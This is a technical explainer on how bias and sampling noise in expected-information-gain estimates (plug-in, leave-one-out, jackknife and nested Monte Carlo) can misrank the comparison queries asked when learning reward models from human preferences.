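# How approximation error in information-gain estimates misdirects active preference learning

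## What an information-gain score measures, and where error enters

Active preference learning is a way of finding out what a person wants by asking them to compare options, with a computer choosing which comparison to ask for next. Each query shows the person two options, such as two chatbot answers or two clips of a robot moving (trajectories), and asks which is better. The computer uses the replies to fit a reward model, a function that gives each option a number meant to reflect how much the person likes it. Engineers then train the chatbot or robot to produce options with high numbers. For language models, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

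People find comparisons easier to give than ideal answers or demonstrations, but a yes-or-no reply carries at most one bit of information. Learning a reward model this way can take thousands of questions, and Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that this is often more than a project can ask people. It therefore helps to choose the questions whose answers would be most informative, which requires a measure of how informative an answer would be before anyone gives it. The usual measure is the expected information gain. In practice a computer can only approximate it, and a bad approximation can lead to asking the wrong questions.

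### Rewards, answers and the posterior

A reward model predicts answers only with the help of an assumption about how people answer. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [r(A) − r(B)]))

The right-hand side is the logistic function applied to β times the reward difference, where β is a scale. With a reward difference of 1, a person with β = 1 chooses A 73% of the time, and a person with β = 3 chooses it 95% of the time. At β = 0, a person chooses A half the time regardless of the rewards. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, interpret β as the reliability of the person answering. They also note that comparisons reveal only differences in reward, since adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction. Comparisons also can't separate β from the units of the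 reward, because doubling β and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

After a handful of answers, many reward models still fit. The posterior is the probability distribution over reward models given the answers so far. Bayes' rule updates it by multiplying each reward model's probability by the probability that model assigned to the person's actual answer, then rescaling so that the total is one. For example, if there are only two reward models, equally likely at the start, and for some query model 1 assigns 0.9 to answer A while model 2 assigns it 0.1, then an answer of A moves the posterior from 50–50 to 90–10.

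Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how spread out a probability distribution is. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is 0.693 nats. A 50–50 split has an entropy of 0.693 nats, a 90–10 split has 0.325 nats, and a certain outcome has zero entropy.

Active learning runs in a loop. The computer scores each query in a pool of candidates, asks the person the highest-scoring one and updates the posterior with the answer. It then scores the pool again, because each answer changes how informative the remaining queries are. In Zhou and Biyik's main experiments, the loop runs 60 times. Pools can be very large, since 1,000 trajectories make 499,500 pairs. Finding the best sequence of questions is NP-hard and infeasible in practice, so most methods optimize only the next question.

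### Two ways to compute one number

The expected information gain (EIG) of a query is the average drop in the entropy of the reward that its answer would bring:

EIG = H[reward] − average over answers of H[reward, given the answer]

For the query above, either answer leaves a 90–10 split or its mirror image, so the EIG is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats.

This definition is awkward to use on a real pool. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, set out the cost: every candidate query needs a trial update of the posterior for every possible answer. Half a million pairs would need a million updates, and with a neural network each update may mean retraining. The entropy of a distribution over a large number of parameters is also notoriously hard to estimate. Houlsby and colleagues avoid both problems with an identity. The EIG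 is the mutual information between answer and reward, and mutual information is symmetric, so the two can trade places:

EIG = H[answer] − average over reward models of H[answer, given the reward model]

The first term is the entropy of the predicted answer, once the probabilities from all the reward models have gone into one average. The second is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even if one knew the reward exactly, which is to say the person's own noise. Both terms concern a yes-or-no variable, whose entropy takes one line of arithmetic, and both need only the current posterior. Here are four queries under the same two equally likely reward models:

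| Probability of answer A (model 1 / model 2) | Entropy of predicted answer | Average entropy under each model | EIG (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.9 / 0.6 | 0.562 | 0.499 | 0.063 |
| 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Under the original definition, scoring the 0.9 / 0.6 query means working out the posterior for each possible answer. Answer A has a 75% chance and would leave a 60–40 posterior, while answer B would leave 20–80. The average entropy of those two posteriors is 0.630, which is 0.063 below the prior entropy of 0.693. The answer-based form gives the same 0.063 directly from the probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, without any trial updates.

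In the 0.5 / 0.5 query, both reward models give each answer a probability of 0.5, as they would for a choice between two identical clips. Either answer leaves the posterior at 50–50, because Bayes' rule multiplies both models' probabilities by 0.5 and rescales. A rule that selects queries with uncertain answers would still rank this one equal to the best in the table, because the answer is unpredictable. Information gain subtracts the uncertainty that would remain in the answer even if the reward were known. Here that is all of the uncertainty, so the query scores zero.

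### Where the method came from and where it is now

In 1956, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed choosing experiments by their information gain. Houlsby and colleagues applied the answer-based form to preferences by treating each comparison as a classification problem, where the input is a pair and the label is the winner. They named the score Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) because it is high where the probable models give firm but conflicting predictions. Entropy-based selection repeatedly selects the noisiest questions, a known fault that they attributed to neglecting the second term.

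In robotics, the main rival to the EIG was volume removal, which picks the query expected to rule out the most candidate rewards. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that two identical trajectories are an optimal query under that rule. A milder case is a robot asking whether to reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The question splits the range of speeds in half, but no person can answer it. Under the EIG, identical trajectories get the lowest possible score. Participants in the user study, 15 with simulations and 12 with a real robot, found the EIG's questions easier to answer.

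Zhou and Biyik compute the same score for neural-network reward models in simulated control tasks. They leave open whether their way of tracking uncertainty will work for reward models the size of a large language model. Researchers working on language models also select queries by uncertainty, but they often use an acquisition score (any number used to rank queries) that takes less computation than the EIG. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind sample sixteen responses to each prompt and pick the pair whose choice probability varies most across 100 small networks attached to one language model. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, this probability varied least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most for "positive" and "Neutral." With fewer than 20,000 simulated choices, their system matched ordinary offline training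 on 200,000, although part of that gain comes from updating the models continuously.

Variance is a reasonable stand-in for the EIG, but ranking queries by variance can give a different order. When the reward models differ only a little, the EIG is roughly the variance of the choice probability divided by 2p(1 − p), where p is the average probability. The same variance therefore gives a higher EIG when p is far from 0.5 than when it is close to 0.5.

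Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, built a similar loop using responses from 30 language models, with a language model as the judge, and used it to compare several selection rules. They report equal or better results with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. But Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found that an entropy-based rule had almost no advantage over random choice.

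### Four places where error enters

The table above is exact because the example has two reward models with stated probabilities. A real project has neither luxury.

The first source of error is having too few samples. It is impossible to average over every possible neural network, so the estimate uses M reward models drawn from the posterior in place of the full posterior. Zhou and Biyik use 5 for an ensemble (several reward models trained separately) and 100 for their other methods. If only two models are drawn from the 50–50 posterior for the 0.9 / 0.1 query, both draws are the same model half the time, and the best query in the table then scores zero. This plug-in estimate is too low on average, but it approaches the true EIG as M grows.

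More samples do not help if they come from the wrong distribution, and with most reward models the posterior is an approximation. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) model the reward with a Gaussian process, a flexible probability distribution over functions. After even one comparison, the exact posterior has no tractable form. They use a Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak, because it is faster than a more accurate method. Suppose the answers so far justify probabilities of 90% and 10% for the two reward models, but an approximate posterior still gives each 50%. The 0.9 / 0.1 query then scores 0.368 nats when its true value is 0.146, and the computer keeps asking about something the answers have largely settled.

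The answer model can be wrong too, and it is used both to predict the answer and to calculate how far that answer will move the posterior. If the assumed β is 2 but the person's real β is 1, a query on which the two reward models predict 0.9 and 0.1 should have predictions of 0.75 and 0.25, and its EIG is 0.131 nats instead of 0.368. Bıyık and Palan's team say that the accuracy of their model of the human limits their method. One remedy, from *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026), is a modified EIG that penalises experiments whose realised gain varies a lot.

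Selecting the query with the highest score adds another error, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) discusses the general effect under the name "Optimizer's Curse", which it credits to Smith and Winkler. A larger pool offers better queries but also more chances for a mediocre one to score too high. If 100 queries are equally informative and each score carries independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, the top score will be 0.125 nats too high on average. With 10,000 queries, the average excess is 0.19 nats.

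### Bias, variance and the order of the queries

If we scored one query many times with fresh samples, the bias would be the difference between the average score and the true EIG, and the variance would be the spread of the scores around their average. Drawing more reward models reduces the variance and the bias that comes from having few of them, but not the bias from a wrong posterior or a wrong β. Variance also biases the winning query's score upward, because picking the maximum favors queries whose scores came out too high by chance.

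The choice of question depends only on the order of the scores, so even a large error is harmless if it leaves the order unchanged. Suppose query X has a true EIG of 0.30 nats and query Y has 0.25. An estimator that halves every score gives 0.15 and 0.125, and still selects X. One that subtracts 0.10 from both scores also selects X. But one that subtracts 0.10 from X alone selects Y, even though its total error is smaller than in the other two cases. This ranking error loses 0.05 nats of expected information, the difference between the two true EIGs.

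Noise likewise affects the ranking less when the two scores share it. If both scores carry independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, Y comes out ahead about 24% of the time. If the noise is mostly shared, with a correlation of 0.9, that falls to about 1%, although each score is as noisy as before. Dinkel, Ana and colleagues (2026) use this in *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models* to choose among engineering experiments. They estimate the difference between two EIGs directly, using the same parameter samples for both so that much of the noise cancels.

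Few real errors, however, are the same for every query. Overstating β, as above, inflates the EIG of the 0.75 / 0.25 query by a factor of 2.8. The same mistake inflates the EIG by only 10% when the reward differences are four times as large, so that the person's choice is nearly certain either way. Overstating β therefore favors queries where the choice is less certain. Sampling bias can also vary with the EIG itself. Dinkel and colleagues found that one estimator's bias usually widened the differences in EIG between experiments, while another's usually narrowed them.

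A less accurate score can still select better data. In the experiments of *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), BALD selected better data than plain answer entropy, even though it tended to be the worse estimator of how much the model's predictions would sharpen in the long run.

An error shared by all the scores matters once a project uses them for something other than ranking. In the 2019 robotics paper by Bıyık and colleagues, the system subtracts the cost of asking from each query's EIG and stops when even the best query comes out negative. An estimator that halves every score would choose the same questions but stop too soon.

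## Scoring comparisons with a small set of sampled reward models

For a yes-or-no comparison, one can calculate exactly how much using a small set of sampled reward models distorts the EIG. Much of the distortion is harmless because it shrinks most scores by about the same proportion. The exception is a query on which a few plausible reward models strongly disagree with all the rest. These figures assume that the sampled models are independent draws from the correct posterior, which real ensembles may not be.

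### The plug-in estimate

Take one query and M sampled reward models. The Bradley-Terry formula turns model i's reward difference into a probability pᵢ that the person chooses answer A. Let p̄ be the average of the M probabilities, and let h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) be the entropy of a yes-or-no answer with probability p. The plug-in estimate is

plug-in = h(p̄) − (1/M) Σ h(pᵢ)

Suppose five models give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Their average is 0.6, which has an entropy of 0.673 nats. The entropies of the five individual probabilities are 0.325, 0.500, 0.611, 0.673 and 0.500, which average 0.522. The score is the difference, 0.151 nats.

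Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, score pairs of recorded robot trajectories this way. They use either an ensemble of 7 reward models or 30 passes through one network with dropout, which switches off a different random part of the network each time. Bıyık and colleagues use the same formula with base-2 logarithms and 100 sampled rewards. They also prove that asking the top-scoring question each time comes close to the best possible sequence of questions, but the proof explicitly ignores sampling error. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes a preference learner whose scores are guaranteed to converge to the exact values as the number of samples grows, provided the samples represent the posterior. This guarantee concerns very large M, so it doesn't establish how accurate the scores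 are with five samples.

### One estimate too low, the other too high

The same score can be written in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a prediction q is from a probability p. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise:

KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

plug-in = (1/M) Σ KL(pᵢ‖p̄)

In this form, the score is the average distance between each model and the group's average. But each model is included in the group's average, so it pulls that average towards itself and looks less unusual than it is. With only one model, the distance is always zero.

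In work on designing experiments, Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues (2019) proved that the score is too low on average. Their paper, *A Unified Stochastic Gradient Approach to Designing Bayesian-Optimal Experiments*, introduced an estimate called prior contrastive estimation. It draws one model, simulates an answer from it, and divides the answer's probability under that model by its average probability under a group that includes the model. The estimate is the logarithm of this ratio, averaged over many repetitions. Including the model that produced the answer tends to make the denominator too large, and the expected estimate never exceeds the true EIG. As the group grows, the expected estimate rises or stays the same.

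In *BALD and BED*, a blog post adapted from a 2022 thesis, Adam Foster showed that the plug-in estimate is the same quantity with two refinements. First, it uses each of the M models in turn as the source of the answer, so no draws are wasted. Second, it sums over both possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, where the original simulates one. This second step, called Rao-Blackwellisation, removes noise without changing the average. The plug-in estimate, like the original, therefore never exceeds the true EIG when averaged over draws of the models.

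The size of the shortfall also has an exact expression. If μ is the average probability over the whole posterior, then, as Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*,

true EIG − expected plug-in = expected KL(p̄‖μ)

The score is too low by the typical distance between the sample average and the true one.

The obvious repair is to compare each model with the average of the others only. This gives the leave-one-out estimate:

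leave-one-out = (1/M) Σ KL(pᵢ‖average of the other M − 1)

For the five models above, the leave-one-out estimate is 0.233 nats, compared with 0.151 for the plug-in estimate. It is a form of nested Monte Carlo that sums over the possible answers exactly. Foster calls it the upper-bound "cousin" of BALD because its expectation never falls below the true EIG. On average, it exceeds the true EIG by the expected value of KL(μ‖average of M − 1 models).

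Both bounds hold only on average over many draws of the models. A single plug-in score can be far too high, and a single leave-one-out score can be far too low.

### Mild disagreement leaves the order alone

To see how large the bias is, expand the entropy of the sample average around μ. The second derivative of h is −1/(μ(1 − μ)), so

h(p̄) ≈ h(μ) + h′(μ)(p̄ − μ) − (p̄ − μ)² / (2μ(1 − μ))

Averaged over draws, the middle term disappears, because p̄ is equally likely to err in either direction in the sense that its mean error is zero. The average of (p̄ − μ)² is Var(p)/M, where Var(p) is the variance of the models' probabilities over the posterior. The other half of the plug-in formula, the average of the separate entropies, has no bias. That leaves

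bias of plug-in ≈ −Var(p) / (2Mμ(1 − μ))

By the same expansion, the EIG is about Var(p) / (2μ(1 − μ)) when disagreement is mild. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) proves a version for any number of answers, in which the information is half the sum of each answer's variance divided by its probability.

The two expressions differ only by a factor of M, so when disagreement is mild, the bias is about 1/M of the true score and the plug-in estimate averages about (M − 1)/M of it. With five models, the estimate for every such query is about 20% too low on average. If the posterior splits evenly between models that give 0.4 and models that give 0.6, the true EIG is 0.0201 nats and the five-model estimate averages 0.0161. For an even split between 0.75 and 0.85, the true EIG is 0.0079 nats and the estimate averages 0.0063. Both estimates average about 80% of the true value, so the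 query with the higher true EIG still has the higher estimate on average.

The leave-one-out estimate compares each of the M sampled reward models with the average of the other M − 1, so its expected value is about M/(M − 1) times the true score. With five models, that is about 125% of the true score for every query.

The approximation's reliability depends on how far the project has progressed. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* proves that once a model has enough data for its posterior to be narrow, the EIG falls in proportion to the number of answers already collected. By that stage, nearly all disagreement is mild. The approximation can fail badly early in a project, or when the answers so far support two quite different accounts of what the person wants.

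### A small minority that strongly dissents

Consider two queries, scored with five models.

On query A, models with 95% of the posterior probability predict one answer with certainty, and the remaining 5% predict the other with certainty. Each model's prediction has zero entropy, so the true EIG is h(0.05) = 0.199 nats. On query B, the posterior is split evenly between models that give one answer a probability of 0.225 and models that give it 0.775. The true EIG is 0.160 nats, so query A is the better question.

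The chance that all five sampled models come from A's majority is 0.95⁵, or 77%, and the score is then exactly zero because their predictions are identical. In another 20% of draws, one model disagrees with the other four and the score is 0.500 nats. The average over all draws is 0.117 nats. Query B behaves much like a case of mild disagreement and averages 0.129 nats, about 80% of its true value, so on average it now scores higher than A, the reverse of their true order.

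The 1/M rule fails for query A because the models are certain. When every probability is 0 or 1, Var(p) equals μ(1 − μ), and the leading bias becomes 1/(2M) nats however the posterior splits. *To BEE or not to BEE* (2025) recounts the equivalent classical result that an entropy estimated from N observations of a variable with m possible values is too low by about (m − 1)/(2N). Five certain reward models are equivalent to five observations of a yes-or-no variable, so the estimate is too low by about 0.1 nats. This error is small for a query worth 0.693 nats, but it is about half the value of a query worth 0.199.

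| Share of posterior in the minority | True EIG (nats) | Average plug-in score | Proportion kept | Draws that score zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.577 | 83% | 6% |
| 20% | 0.500 | 0.380 | 76% | 33% |
| 5% | 0.199 | 0.117 | 59% | 77% |
| 1% | 0.056 | 0.025 | 44% | 95% |

Five reward models that are each certain of their answer can also produce only three different scores. Christensen and colleagues prove that the possible scores correspond to the ways of dividing the models among the answers. Five models can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, which gives scores of 0, 0.500 and 0.673 nats. A query with a true information gain of 0.199 nats must therefore score either 0 or at least two and a half times its true value. In a pool of half a million pairs, a great many queries will tie.

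The reversal does not require the models to be completely certain. If A's majority gives the first answer a probability of 0.99 and its minority gives that answer 0.01, A's true EIG is 0.168 nats, still more than B's 0.160. A's five-model plug-in estimate averages 0.106, still less than B's 0.129.

### Why these queries can matter most

Three-quarters of query A's EIG comes from an unlikely answer. The majority answer has a 95% probability under the posterior and yields only 0.051 nats. The minority answer yields 3.0 nats because it rules out the reward models that hold 95% of the posterior probability. If the sample includes no reward model that predicts the minority answer, the EIG estimate omits this contribution.

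Missing it can also do much more harm than one would expect from 0.199 nats, since information gain doesn't measure the harm done if the majority is wrong. Suppose that 95% of the reward models give high scores to long answers with many citations, even when the citations are invented, and 5% heavily penalise invented citations. Engineers who train a chatbot on the average reward will get a chatbot that invents citations. If the minority is right, one question would have revealed the mistake. Query B may concern something as minor as whether the person likes bullet points, but the estimate will usually rank it first.

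The same M models score every query in the pool. If none of them penalizes invented citations, every question about invented citations scores near zero, and adding more such questions to the pool does not help. A learner with a stopping rule like that of Bıyık's team could stop without asking any of them.

How long the learner neglects A depends on where its models come from. A learner that draws five new models from the posterior after every answer has about a 23% chance per round of including one that disagrees with the majority on A. When it does, A scores at least 0.500 and easily beats B, so the neglect is unlikely to be permanent. A learner that trains five networks at the start and only updates them will keep neglecting A if all five agree on it, unless later answers happen to shift one of them to the minority prediction.

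### The leave-one-out estimate errs the other way

Leaving each model out of its own comparison overcorrects on these same queries. If one of the five models dissents on query A with complete certainty, the other four all give its answer a probability of zero, so the divergence divides by zero and the score is infinite. This happens in 20% of draws, which makes the expected score infinite. In the 77% of draws with no dissenter, the leave-one-out score is zero, like the plug-in score. Foster and colleagues explain more generally that estimates that leave out the model behind the answer fail when all the other samples miss the region where that answer is likely.

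The logistic function never reaches 0 or 1, so the leave-one-out score stays finite under a Bradley-Terry model, but it can still be impossibly high. If four of five sampled reward models give a probability of 0.99 and the fifth gives 0.01, the score is 1.10 nats, although a yes-or-no answer can carry at most 0.693. Averaged over samples, the estimate is 0.244 nats, while the true value is 0.168.

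That is enough to reverse a ranking in the opposite direction. An even split between 0.21 and 0.79 has a true EIG of 0.179 nats, more than the 0.168 of the softened query A, but its leave-one-out score averages only 0.227, which is lower than query A's. The leave-one-out estimate therefore tends to overvalue queries on which a minority of the sampled models differ from the rest, while the plug-in estimate tends to undervalue them.

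*Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the wider field, shows the same problem in an example simple enough to solve exactly. An upward-biased estimate obscured which experiment was best. The bias was largest for the experiments that would narrow the posterior most, where a few samples drawn beforehand are least likely to fall where the posterior is concentrated.

### Noise remains after the bias has gone

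The bias falls in proportion to 1/M as models are added. The noise from sampling the models at random usually falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√M. In the original example, with a fully certain minority of 5%, the average scores return to the right order at ten models, but the choice in any one round needs far more models to become reliable. The last column assumes that a model's prediction for query A is independent of its prediction for query B.

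| Models (M) | Average score of A (true 0.199) | Average score of B (true 0.160) | Draws with no dissenter on A | Draws in which B scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.117 | 0.129 | 77% | 73% |
| 10 | 0.147 | 0.145 | 60% | 60% |
| 30 | 0.179 | 0.155 | 21% | 52% |
| 100 | 0.193 | 0.158 | 0.6% | 26% |

At 100 models, the bias on query A is only 0.005 nats, but the standard deviation of its score is about 0.06. On average, the sample contains five models that disagree with the majority on A, and if it contains three or fewer, B ranks above A. Query B's score varies little between samples because the models split evenly on it, and a small imbalance in that split has little effect on the entropy. Even a perfect bias correction would not prevent this kind of ranking error.

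The plug-in formula avoids simulation noise by summing over both possible answers to a comparison, which takes almost no extra computation. When there are too many possible answers to list, a program has to estimate the score by simulating an answer from each model instead. For the five models with probabilities from 0.2 to 0.9, simulating one answer each would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.21 nats to a score of 0.151. The plug-in formula still uses only these five models, so it cannot account for a dissenting model outside the sample.

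There is little direct evidence on how many models preference learning needs. Shin and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop, using information gain with ensembles of 3, 7 and 14 reward models. The final returns were 1,089, 1,092 and 1,129, and they conclude that information gain may work with fewer models than a simpler measure of disagreement. However, each figure combines only three runs. The task is also a poor test of reward learning. In their benchmark on the same data, a constant reward gave a return of 1,193 and the true reward gave 1,152. If the robot hops as well with an uninformative reward, its return isn't evidence of whether a larger ensemble chose better questions.

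### What corrections can and cannot repair

For mild disagreement, the natural correction is to multiply the plug-in score by M/(M − 1). This brings the scores close to their true values but doesn't change the ranking of the queries. The correction also isn't right for every query, and Christensen and colleagues point out that no universal factor of this form exists for the KL divergence.

Averaging the plug-in and leave-one-out estimates also works well in the mild case. With five models, the plug-in estimate is 80% of the true value and the leave-one-out estimate is 125%, so their average is 102.5%. On query A, the average is infinite because the leave-one-out estimate is infinite.

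Christensen and colleagues use the jackknife, a general method from the 1950s. It recomputes the plug-in score M times with a different model missing each time, and then combines the results:

jackknife = M × (score with all models) − (M − 1) × (average score with one missing)

If the bias is proportional to 1/M, the two terms cancel it exactly. The method is equivalent to plotting the scores at M and M − 1 models against 1/M, drawing a straight line through them, and reading off the value where 1/M is zero. *ML-PWS* (2025), which concerns the information shared by two signals over time, applies the same idea to estimates at several values of M. Neither version needs new model evaluations once the predictions exist.

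In tests on two image datasets, the jackknife made an ensemble's average score nearly independent of the ensemble's size. Christensen and colleagues warn that the jackknife may not remove the bias with few samples, particularly if the predictions are nearly certain. Query A has both few samples and nearly certain predictions.

| Estimate with five models | Average for A (true 0.199) | Average for B (true 0.160) |
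|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.117 | 0.129 |
| Plug-in × 5/4 | 0.146 | 0.161 |
| Jackknife | 0.161 | 0.161 |
| Leave-one-out | infinite | 0.202 |
| Average of plug-in and leave-one-out | infinite | 0.166 |

The jackknife does best here, but it only achieves a tie. All five estimates also give query A a score of zero in the same 77% of draws. When five models agree exactly, no formula applied to their predictions can show that a sixth would have disagreed. The plug-in and leave-one-out estimates are then identical too, so a small gap between them doesn't prove that the score is accurate.

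A small sample can miss the minority of reward models that disagree with the rest, and the only remedy is to sample more models. It takes 59 independent draws to have a 95% chance of including at least one member of a 5% minority, and 299 draws for a 1% minority. Scoring with that many takes fairly little compute, because each model evaluates each trajectory once and the rest is arithmetic on pairs. Training them takes much more. Shin and colleagues mention that 14 networks took significantly longer to train than 7. Methods that vary only a small part of one network can supply a hundred reward models with much less compute, though their samples may be less varied.

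The EIG can sometimes be computed without samples. The answer to a comparison depends on the reward model only through the difference in reward between the two options. If the posterior for that difference is Gaussian, and the cumulative normal distribution function replaces the logistic function in the answer model, Houlsby and colleagues can compute the EIG from the mean and variance of the difference. One of the two terms in the EIG is then exact, and the error in the other is at most 0.27%. This removes the sampling error, but a Gaussian has a single peak, so it cannot represent a posterior in which 95% of the models give one answer a probability near 1 and the other 5% give it a probability near 0.

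## Estimating the score when answers are rankings, ratings or text

For a yes-or-no comparison, a program can go through both possible answers and weight each by its probability. The same approach works for a rating from one to five, which has five possible answers, and for an ordering of four responses, which has 24. But ten responses have 3,628,800 possible orderings, and nobody can list every possible written reply. For these questions, the program has to use a sample of simulated answers, which introduces a new error that varies from query to query.

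### Simulating the answers

The standard method is nested Monte Carlo. The program draws a reward model from the posterior and simulates an answer from it. It then divides the answer's probability under that model by its average probability under M newly drawn reward models, and takes the logarithm. Repeating this N times and averaging gives the score:

nested estimate = (1/N) Σ [ ln P(yᵢ | rᵢ) − ln( (1/M) Σ P(yᵢ | r′ⱼ) ) ]

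Here rᵢ is the model that produced answer yᵢ, and the r′ⱼ are the M models in the inner average. That average is right in expectation, but its logarithm isn't. If the inner average comes out 50% too low, its logarithm falls by 0.693, while an average 50% too high raises it by only 0.405. The logarithm is therefore too low on average, and subtracting it makes the score too high. Beck, Dia and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Bayesian experimental design*, give the size of the error:

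bias ≈ V / (2M)

Dividing each reward model's probability for an answer by the models' average probability for that answer gives a ratio. V is the variance of this ratio across models, averaged over answers. It is large when each answer is likely under only a few of the models.

Suppose a person picks the best of ten responses. The posterior contains ten equally likely kinds of reward model, each of which gives a different response a probability of 0.9 and splits the remaining 0.1 equally among the other nine. Ten answers are few enough to sum over, so we can compute the exact EIG, which is 1.758 nats, and V is 7.1. For a yes-or-no query with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the EIG is 0.368 nats and V is 0.64. The ten-way question provides about five times as much information, but its estimate has eleven times the bias when M is large. At M = 10, its nested estimate averages 2.33 nats, which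 exceeds the maximum of 2.30 for a choice among ten.

Increasing N reduces the noise but not this bias. Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues analysed how to divide a fixed amount of computation between N and M in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017). For smooth problems, the expected squared error shrinks like 1/N + 1/M², where the first term is variance and the second is squared bias. With a total of T = N × M probability calculations, the best allocation makes N proportional to M². The squared error then falls as T^(−2/3), compared with 1/T for ordinary Monte Carlo. Halving the typical error therefore takes eight times the computation, rather than four times.

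For the ten-way question, the best way to divide a million calculations is to set M to about 244 and N to about 4,100, which gives a typical error of 0.025 nats. Using eight million calculations, with M = 488 and N = 16,400, reduces the typical error to 0.013 nats.

Rainforth and colleagues also proved that when the number of possible answers is finite, the estimate regains the ordinary Monte Carlo convergence rate, because the program can estimate each answer's average probability separately. Ratings and short rankings therefore don't need nested estimation.

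### Reusing the same reward models

A preference learner that keeps 100 reward models has no additional ones to use for the inner average. Dinkel and colleagues face a similar constraint because each new parameter sample in their engineering problems requires running a computationally demanding simulation. They compare two ways of using one set of samples for both averages.

The reuse estimate includes the model that produced the answer in the inner average. It is the plug-in estimate with simulated answers instead of the exact sum, and it is too low on average for the same reason. The leave-one-out estimate excludes that model, so only the upward error from the logarithm remains.

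Both errors tend to grow with the true EIG, which changes the gaps between queries. Here are the average scores for the two queries above, using ten sampled reward models:

| Estimate | Yes-or-no query | Ten-way query | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True EIG | 0.368 | 1.758 | 1.390 |
| Reuse | 0.335 | 1.383 | 1.048 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.408 | 2.384 | 1.976 |

The reuse estimate narrows the gap by a quarter, and the leave-one-out estimate widens it by more than 40%. Neither changes the order here, but with a narrower gap, the same noise is more likely to put the wrong query first. This is why Dinkel and colleagues recommend leaving the model out, even though the leave-one-out score is further from the truth in this example. They report that they usually observe this widening, but it isn't a theorem.

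Their main test has ten possible experiments whose EIGs can be calculated exactly from a formula. The best has an EIG of 8.485 nats and the second best 8.082, a difference of about 5%. They ran each method 1,000 times and counted how often it picked the best experiment. Their preferred method is the leave-one-out estimate with 100 simulated measurements for each parameter sample, which reduces the noise without further runs of the expensive model. To reach 100% accuracy, it needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as the reuse estimate and about a hundredth as many as nested Monte Carlo with fresh inner samples.

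Part of the improvement came from scoring every experiment with the same parameter samples, a technique called common random numbers. In the test on the timing of blood samples, leave-one-out did better than the reuse estimate with common random numbers but slightly worse without them, presumably because the reuse estimate is less noisy. A preference learner that scores its whole pool with the same reward models already has this advantage.

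### Comparing queries directly

A fixed number of samples is wasteful when most candidates are clearly poor, and nobody knows in advance how many samples the close calls need. Dinkel and colleagues therefore add samples in rounds of eight and drop candidates along the way. In each round, the program finds the current leader and compares it with every remaining rival:

1. For each parameter sample, subtract the rival's contribution to the score from the leader's.
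2. Redraw this list of differences at random, with replacement, 100,000 times. This is called bootstrapping.
3. Count the share of redrawn lists in which the leader has the higher average.
4. Drop the rival if the share exceeds 99% in three consecutive rounds.

The process stops when one candidate remains. On the ten-experiment test, it found the best one in all 1,000 runs with either version of the leave-one-out estimate and in 99.8% of runs with the reuse estimate. It succeeded in 100% of runs with every estimate on the blood-sampling problem and on a choice of ventilator settings for a lung model. In a fourth problem, about how to load a metal specimen, it picked the reference answer in 99% of runs with the reuse estimate and in every run with the others.

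Bootstrapping measures how much the average difference would vary with another draw from the same list. It can't reveal a bias that affects the whole list, or a kind of reward model that the sample lacks. In the previous section's example, 5% of the posterior disagrees with the rest on query A, and query B has a lower EIG. By the third round the program has 24 reward models, and there is a 29% chance that none of them belongs to A's minority. If none does, every contribution to A's score is zero, practically every redrawn list favours B, and the program drops A with apparent confidence. A larger first round would make this less likely.

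### When a small bias is harmless

Huan and Marzouk (2011), in *Simulation-based optimal Bayesian experimental design for nonlinear systems*, expected this bias to have little effect overall. They argued that the best experiment will hardly change as long as the bias leaves the relative values intact. On a simple problem with one unknown parameter and 1,000 inner samples, they measured a bias of about 0.5% of the score, whether or not they reused samples. They also noted that reuse prevents infinite scores when samples are few. But they measured the bias for only one experiment, so their result doesn't show how much it varies between experiments, and that variation is what can change the ranking.

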